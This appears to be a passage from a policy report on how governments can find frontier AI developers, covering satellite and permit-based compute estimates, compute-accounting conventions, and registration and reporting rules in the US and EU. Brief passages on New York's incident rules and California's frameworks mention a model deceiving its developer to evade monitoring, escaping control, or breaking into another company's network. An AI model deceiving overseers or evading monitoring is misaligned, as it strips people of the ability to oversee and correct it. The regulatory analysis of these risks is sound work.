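Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage also varies widely between companies. Their dataset contains 149,000 of Meta's H100s and 8,000 of Google's, a ratio of almost 19 to 1, whereas public reports suggest 350,000 for Meta and 170,000 for Google, or about 2 to 1. Google had also probably made more than four million of its own chips, called TPUs, of which the dataset covers less than 4 per cent. Nvidia and its customers like to announce large installations,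 whereas Google uses its TPUs internally and has little reason to publicise them. Pilz and colleagues therefore declined to compare individual companies. They trusted the broader pattern, in which companies owned about 80 per cent of capacity and the United States hosted about 75 per cent.

### From a satellite image to an owner

Epoch AI also finds and measures AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts usually start from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it resembled an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana, so they could identify both the location and the owner from the design.

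From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by looking for cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits often list the number of generators, the planned number of buildings and the facility's owner.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates how compute can be estimated from such details. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power it can use. One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch estimates cooling capacity from visible features like these, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts 210.5 MW for this building.

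A permit document allows a check. It gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversions, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The estimate from the image is within 1 per cent of this.

The analysts next find the IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. Some of the cooling removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so they divide the cooling capacity by an overhead factor. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's database entry for September 2026, puts the whole site's IT power at 237 MW. For a company like Google, Epoch normally assumes that a facility's total power is 1.2 times its IT power, which would be about 284 MW here.

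To get from power to chips, the analysts use the following formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

Epoch seldom knows which chips a data center contains, so it infers the type from what the company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. At Omaha, it assumes a mix of four types of TPU. If every chip instead drew 700 watts, like an H100, with the overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch uses for non-Nvidia servers, each would need 1,218 watts and the site could power about 195,000 of them. Epoch's actual estimate, based on the mix of TPUs, is the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

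Epoch rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on eight-bit numbers. If the entire site trained a single model at 40 per cent of its peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws, in about a week.

The last step is to name the developer. Epoch's entry lists Google as the owner of the chips without qualification, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Even at a site where the company that owns the chips builds frontier models, outsiders have to guess who is using them.

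### How wrong the estimates can be

The close match at Omaha may make the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted its cooling model partly by comparing it with reference figures. According to manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half the prediction. Epoch's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values based on other evidence, such as known chip counts. Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means a range of roughly 170 to 330 MW, which doesn't include the error from a wrong guess about the chips.

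Misreading an image can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts applied their cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another team might struggle to reproduce this step. Several independent sources help. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147 megawatts.

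Errors of this size are often tolerable when the aim is to identify developers. The owner of the Omaha site could plainly train a frontier model, whether the site would need five days or ten to perform 10^26 operations. A 40 per cent error matters much more when a site's owner is close to a legal threshold.

Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for early December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

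Epoch's data are more likely to miss some kinds of data centre than others. Epoch says it misses many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. Permits are easiest to find in the United States, and many local governments elsewhere do not put them online. Covering 46 per cent of the world's compute also does not mean covering 46 per cent of its developers, because a company with a dozen campuses appears a dozen times, while a developer that rents a few thousand chips may not appear at all.

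### Owners, tenants and developers

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site in New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. In the same month, Epoch also called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The order depends on the measure because chips differ in how much they compute per watt.

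Turning this ranking into a list of developers takes more work. Anthropic uses the New Carlisle site as a customer of Amazon, but a researcher might find Amazon's name first in the building records. At Abilene, the AI developer is OpenAI, a customer of Oracle, and a third company, Crusoe, published figures for the site's power and chips. Epoch says that AI companies' rental arrangements for a particular site are often secret, including how much of the site each customer uses.

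The company using a data center can also change. xAI built Colossus in Memphis and trained its Grok-3 model there. In a later table of record-holding sites, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, even in the rows for September 2024 and February 2025. The column presumably shows the present user. A reader who assumed it showed the user at each date would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was using the machine when Grok-3 was trained.

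Surveys can also miss a developer because of how they define a single site. Pilz and colleagues knew of 30,000 Nvidia H20 chips that DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out of the analysis because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place. Epoch AI uses a looser definition, counting buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. Neither definition covers a training run spread over distant campuses. Pilz and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models this way, so a developer's capacity can be larger than that of any single site.

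Pilz and colleagues tested how well developers can be identified from their hardware by taking the 25 largest known training runs and looking for a matching system in their dataset. They found a plausible match for about half, but official confirmation for only a third. They found no match for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers of these models were already known because they sell them openly. For such companies, hardware data mainly shows how much larger the next model could be.

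A huge data centre is evidence that its user could train a huge model, but not that it has done so. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

### Capable models from less compute

Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's shift in effort toward post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a vast body of text. In one common form of post-training, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI could gain more by improving this stage than by expanding the first.

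The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not published either total. If it is right, ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. An official using compute would still have identified the right company, because OpenAI remained one of the largest users of compute throughout. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against using compute to measure a model's risk than against using it to find leading developers.

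Distillation is a greater problem for finding developers. A developer trains a small model, the "student", on answers written by a larger one, the "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. By the rule of six, training a hypothetical student with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of the teacher's output would take 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about 15 hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A single chip would not be visible in satellite images. How dangerous the student could be depends on the teacher and on what the answers were about, and neither can be inferred from the amount of compute used to train the student.

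Raw speed can also understate how useful hardware is. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but Pilz and colleagues note that it runs finished models about as well on some tasks because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Post-training that relies on a model making many attempts involves running the model a lot, so a developer with H20s may be better equipped for it than a count of operations suggests.

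### What to count

The total for the distilled model can also depend heavily on the accounting rule. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates.

| What the total includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Training the student and writing its training data | 1.04 × 10^21 |
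| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 3 × 10^25 |

These figures all describe the same small model, but the largest is about 700,000 times the smallest. The first is the most useful for working out who could afford to make the model. The last is probably a better guide to where its abilities came from, but counting this way would give anyone who briefly retrained a large downloaded model an enormous total and make them look like a frontier developer.

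Post-training raises a similar question. If a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and learns from three of them, a count could include the computation for all 100 or only the three. Including them all seems more sensible if the aim is to measure the resources a developer used, since the developer could not have found the three good attempts without running the others.

Estimates of hardware also depend on conventions. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and over the past decade developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and, increasingly, 8-bit ones. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, American systems have 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones when both use 16-bit numbers, but 7.7 times when measured in H100-equivalents, which are based on each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds that assume sparsity,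 a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most uses, so Epoch halves them.

Outsiders can at least make their figures comparable with one another by stating which convention they follow. But they depend on the developer's records to know how many attempts a model discarded, how much of its training data another model wrote, and how often a run crashed and restarted.

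## Reporting and registration laws in the United States

A government can order AI developers to report information that outside researchers usually cannot obtain, such as a developer's own count of the computation used to build a model. Developers that comply also identify themselves. American authorities have tried this since 2023, first through a presidential order that the next president cancelled and then through state laws, one of which comes with a public register.

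### A register that buyers would have to check

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a federal registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers of large models would have to give the government details of each model in confidence. Anyone buying AI services would have to check that the underlying model was registered.

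The duty on buyers is clever because it shares the search for unregistered developers among all law-abiding customers. A regulator working alone would have to search the whole economy. Developers that stay off the register lose those customers, but this does not deter a developer that has no customers, such as one that keeps its model for its own use.

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues developed the idea in more detail. After comparing registers in other industries, they recommended that developers report each model's architecture, size, training computation and training data. They proposed fines for failing to register, but would enforce registration mainly by forbidding third parties to use unregistered models. Registration is a lighter measure than licensing because the state records a model without having to approve it, but Congress has adopted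 neither version.

### Two presidential orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government but did not create a register. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or planning to, had to report their training plans, who held the finished models and how the models had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Until officials chose a better definition, the duty to report on models applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold could have covered developers of specialised biological models, whom most later rules leave out.

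The duty ended before it became routine. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office. He revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026).

Trump signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. News accounts give different impressions of whether developers must now notify the government, perhaps because the plan changed several times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have required the review of new models. A later draft allowed the government 90 days with a model before its release, and the signed order allows up to 30.

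Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause of the signed order that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the section on testing. That clause alone would not exclude a simple duty to notify, but the rest of the section does not create one. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts only if a developer chooses to submit a model. Agencies then use a classified benchmark to test the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. If it scores high enough, they designate it a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

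Testing what a model can do could identify a small model that is dangerously good at hacking, which counting training operations could miss. But a developer that never submits a model will not appear in the process, and because the benchmark is secret, it may not know that its model would qualify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order, according to Geo News. The government already knew about these three companies. The order can help officials learn more about their models, but it is a poor way to discover new developers.

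### Three states, two thresholds

California was the first state to act, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes it as a pared-down successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Among other things, lawmakers removed a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible.

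New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. The amendments aligned the act's main definitions with California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill.

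The three laws classify developers using the same two tests. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, including businesses unrelated to AI.

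In the final RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate has published, the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by calling most of its work post-training. The Act does not explain how to treat crashed runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data.

The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. This appears to exclude someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it briefly, because someone else performed the operations that went into the original. Avoiding the definition by dividing a training run among several companies is harder, because "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert. Counting affiliates' revenue also addresses part of the displacement problem seen in China's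 energy-saving programme.

The main duties in California and New York are as follows, based on the New York text and on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026):

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Yes | Yes |
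| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
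| Register | Large frontier developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |

A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can presumably write each document once. Illinois has similar requirements and also requires independent audits of compliance.

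The duty to report incidents is narrow. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the trained values inside it) or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is a separate category, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's network and injured nobody, depending on how the model broke in and how much damage followed.

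### New York's portal

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and will enforce the registration rules. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

A developer must give its legal name, any other names it trades under, its main address, its offices in New York, and three people officials can contact. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must also list everyone who has held a stake of 5 per cent or more at any time in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the developer needs to list only owners of at least 50 per cent. Developers share the office's running costs.

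This differs from the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors in several ways. DIGIT registers companies rather than models, and it must publish the list of companies that have filed, though without their contact details. The Act also omits the proposed duty on buyers, so a bank in Manhattan will be able to check whether the maker of its chatbot has registered, but the Act does not require it to.

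So the state has to find developers who fail to register. The Act forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a filing is missing, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's costs. A full year of fines would total $365,000, or 0.07 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each subsequent one. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state may take enforcement action over missing registrations, but that a spokesperson would not explain how.

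The state has other ways to notice a missing developer. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. But the Act contains no equivalent of OSHA's random visits to workplaces that had not sent in their data.

Press reports on the opening of the portal name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to register, but do not say that either has done so. DIGIT does not have to publish the list until the Act takes effect. The first list will probably be short and contain familiar names, since so few American firms work at the frontier. It would then be useful to officials for the ownership details and for knowing whom to call in an emergency.

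### The tests applied to three developers

A large American laboratory such as OpenAI clearly meets both tests, so every duty in the table applies to it. Under these laws, officials learn little about who the laboratory is but a good deal about its safety procedures, and the laboratory is legally accountable for following its published framework.

Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, spent $600 million on computing and earned $20 million in revenue. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. Its investors' revenue counts only if they control the company. The start-up must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model and report critical incidents, but it need not register, publish a framework or tell the state about internal use.

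Even a start-up's remaining duties are weakly enforced. The civil penalty clauses in California's and New York's AI laws refer to violations by large frontier developers, so neither law sets a fine for a start-up that conceals an incident. Either state's attorney general might be able to use another law. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue first passes the threshold in 2027 will not count as "large" until 2028.

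The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated this start-up differently. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in total spending on computing for frontier models. The start-up spent six times that amount, assuming the money went on such models. The first version also covered models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million, which would have left out the cheapest copies. The March 2026 amendments dropped both provisions.

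The third developer, a foreign company that publishes its models for anyone to download, may fall below the laws' compute threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only about a seventeenth of the threshold amount, and the model could still be useful to a criminal.

If the company exceeds 10^26, the RAISE Act may well apply to it. The Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" wholly or partly in New York, and deploying includes making a model available for others to copy. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that having headquarters elsewhere does not by itself exempt a company. However, collecting a fine could be difficult if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

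An American cloud company that hosts the foreign model would be much easier to reach. But it did not train the model, so it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer. It may still risk being fined, because the clause on daily fines refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A duty on buyers, as in the 2023 proposal, would have covered this case by making the host refuse an unregistered model. The foreign developer would then have had a commercial reason to register, even if no court could compel it.

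### Regulating companies or models

The start-up falls outside the strictest rules because of its revenue, and the foreign developer does so possibly because of its model. In their Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company's characteristics, rather than the model's, to decide who has to comply, so their sample law uses the $1 billion spending test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that compute is hard to count and an increasingly poor indicator of capability. They add that states may count it differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. The law could instead list dangerous abilities and regulate any model that shows one, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, which the public depends on them to do.

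A larger part of the argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A group of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even though each small one took little compute to train. Two models can also be riskier in combination, and Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. A regulator that examines them one at a time could approve both.

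They compare banks with drug companies. Regulators assess drugs one by one because a maker's later actions do not usually make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. An AI system in wide use seems more like the financial product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on the developer's response to new attacks.

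This is a good argument about what to regulate, but it has its own problems as a way of deciding whom to regulate. Spending is also open to interpretation. The sample law counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities, so a company's accountants would have to decide how much of a chip purchase served such research and how much served customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that lawmakers could count only spending on compute, which would be simpler.

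Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports this worry about both the 10^26 test and the $500 million test, and a $1 billion test would probably have the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if AI takes over much of AI research, it may find ways to train powerful models with less compute, which would undermine compute thresholds. Cheaper training would also let newcomers build powerful models for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not present their approach as a complete system, and they leave specialised AI to other laws.

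The state laws combine criteria based on the company with criteria based on the model. Revenue is a characteristic of the company, but a company is covered only if it trains a model of a certain size, and most of its duties concern models of that size. As a result, if a large laboratory releases a small model trained with less than 10^26 operations, New York requires no transparency report for it, however capable it is. OpenAI's o1-mini would probably have been such a case. A law that fully followed Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning would cover o1-mini, because the duties would extend to everything the company does at the frontier.

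### Models used only inside a company

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it, for instance by having it trade on financial markets or do AI research. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. Transparency reports do not solve this problem, because developers only have to publish them when they deploy a model. New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for evaluation.

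According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The frameworks must also cover how developers manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, developers send a summary of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York has much the same requirements, but developers there send the summaries to DIGIT. The summaries are confidential, so the public may learn nothing from them.

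Suppose a large laboratory begins training a model in January 2027, its own engineers start using it heavily in April, and customers get access in September. New York's current guidance makes each summary due 30 days after the quarter ends, so officials would receive the first summary covering the engineers' use by 30 July, about six months after training began and more than a month before the public heard of the model. That is useful notice of a release, but it helps less if the danger lies in what the model does inside the company between April and July.

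Much depends on the developer's judgement. New York's Act does not define "extensively". It calls for a summary of "any assessment" of internal risks, and the developer decides how to carry out the assessments, within the framework it wrote. In California, a developer can also set its own reasonable schedule for reporting.

The revenue test creates a bigger gap. A company that keeps its best model to itself may have little revenue because it has little to sell. Unless a wealthy parent company controls it, it can train a frontier model and use it privately for years without owing the state a registration, framework or summary. It would have to report a critical incident, but the state would have to rely on the company's word that none had occurred. A test based on spending would cover the company, since it cannot train a frontier model without paying for the chips. Revenue therefore seems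 to me the wrong test for finding developers of unreleased models.

### Putting the laws into practice

California's law has been in force for less than a year, so most judgements of it concern its design. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 study of all three laws, *Regulating the Frontier*, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This view is notable because the think tank generally favours light regulation. It also fits the RAISE Act's findings, in which New York's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but complained that the information was not always consistent or sufficient.

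*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report published in November, describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check the companies' claims. The report considers some basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

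Two of the people involved have since joined companies that such laws regulate. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 register proposal and was in the Carnegie report's writing group, now works at Anthropic. Ball, who was in the report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. According to the report, both finished their contributions before they moved. The report also calls for stronger checks, and a company trying to avoid such checks would be unlikely to call for them.

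Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this problem, but an auditor can visit only a company that somebody has already identified.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of advisers that included Hadfield. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would require independent testing during training as well as before release, widen incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The shutdown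 power revives, in a different form, an idea that lawmakers had dropped from SB 1047.

The legislature may change or reject these proposals. They would require better knowledge of developers than SB 53 now provides. Independent testers cannot examine a model during training unless they know that training is under way, and an emergency order has to reach whoever controls the computers. Newsom recently signed a law creating a state register of AI auditors, but California still has no register of the developers they would audit.

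## Official registers in the European Union and China

The EU AI Act provides two ways to identify developers. The developer of a very powerful general-purpose model must report it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can also designate such models itself. The developer of a system with a sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring, must enter it in a database before selling it. China has required developers to make a different kind of filing since 2022, and its internet regulator publishes their names.

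### Models with "systemic risk"

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

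The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of that part of the Act, sets out the procedure for finding such models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Notice before the condition is met is important because training can be fast. On the assumptions used earlier for Google's site in Omaha, a developer using the whole site could perform 10^25 operations in about 18 hours. If the two weeks began only when the model reached the threshold, it could be far beyond it before officials heard of it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should therefore estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins.

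The Commission can designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rules, lists criteria besides compute, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The presumption wouldn't cover the imaginary model from the first section, which took 6 × 10^24 operations, but the Commission could still designate it. The Commission could also designate a distilled model that took very little compute, if somebody noticed it.

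A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission of a model, by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject weak arguments. If the Commission designates a model itself, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer can try again after another six months.

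The guidelines also treat anyone who modifies somebody else's model as its provider under the Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 additional operations. Removing a downloaded model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule leaves out a few dangerous people along with the thousands who make harmless changes.

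Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list as of December 2026, so nobody can yet use it to identify the developers. The list would probably be fairly long, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models by June 2025 that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP.

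The nearest public substitute is the list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. But companies can sign without having such a model, and Meta refused to sign in 2025, although it was an obvious candidate.

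### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

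The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The fact that a company received no request is therefore poor evidence that its models are harmless.

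The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. In effect, the AI Office used missing paperwork to choose some of its targets, as OSHA does. This method works only for companies the Office already knows are developers.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48 adds that they include Chinese firms. Some outlets name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Euractiv asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none replied immediately.

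Even so, the AI Office had enough information to send requests to more than 30 model developers, several times the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Mätzler also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Officials must therefore have sorted the recipients into two classes, whether or not they have published the result.

The requests are a fairly mild measure and do not imply that the recipient has broken the law. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require specific changes. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum fine for poor safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In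 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. These companies could be especially useful because they know whose model they are using. Unlike buyers under Hadfield's proposed American register, they do not have to check that the developer has registered.

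### Registering high-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for a narrower category, "high-risk AI systems". A guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, *High-risk AI systems*, describes two groups of systems in this category. The first is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The second is systems intended for one of the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III. Only systems in the second group have to be registered in the EU database.

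In the European Union, the developer decides whether its system counts as high-risk. Even if the system is used in an area the law lists as high-risk, the developer can claim an exemption if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

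Article 49, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), still requires a developer that claims the exemption to register both itself and the system before putting the system on the market. This is sensible, because if exempt systems stayed off the register, authorities couldn't distinguish a developer that wrongly called its product harmless from one that had never built anything. With the exemptions on record, an authority can pick some at random and check them.

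The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database describe some further rules:

- Developers have to prove who they are before they can register a system.
- Public authorities must register their use of a listed system, but private companies that merely use one need not.
- Systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national databases instead.
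- Entries in certain security-related areas are visible only to specific national authorities.

Because of the last two rules, members of the public who search the database will not find some of the systems that could do the most harm. An official in one country may not see all of them either.

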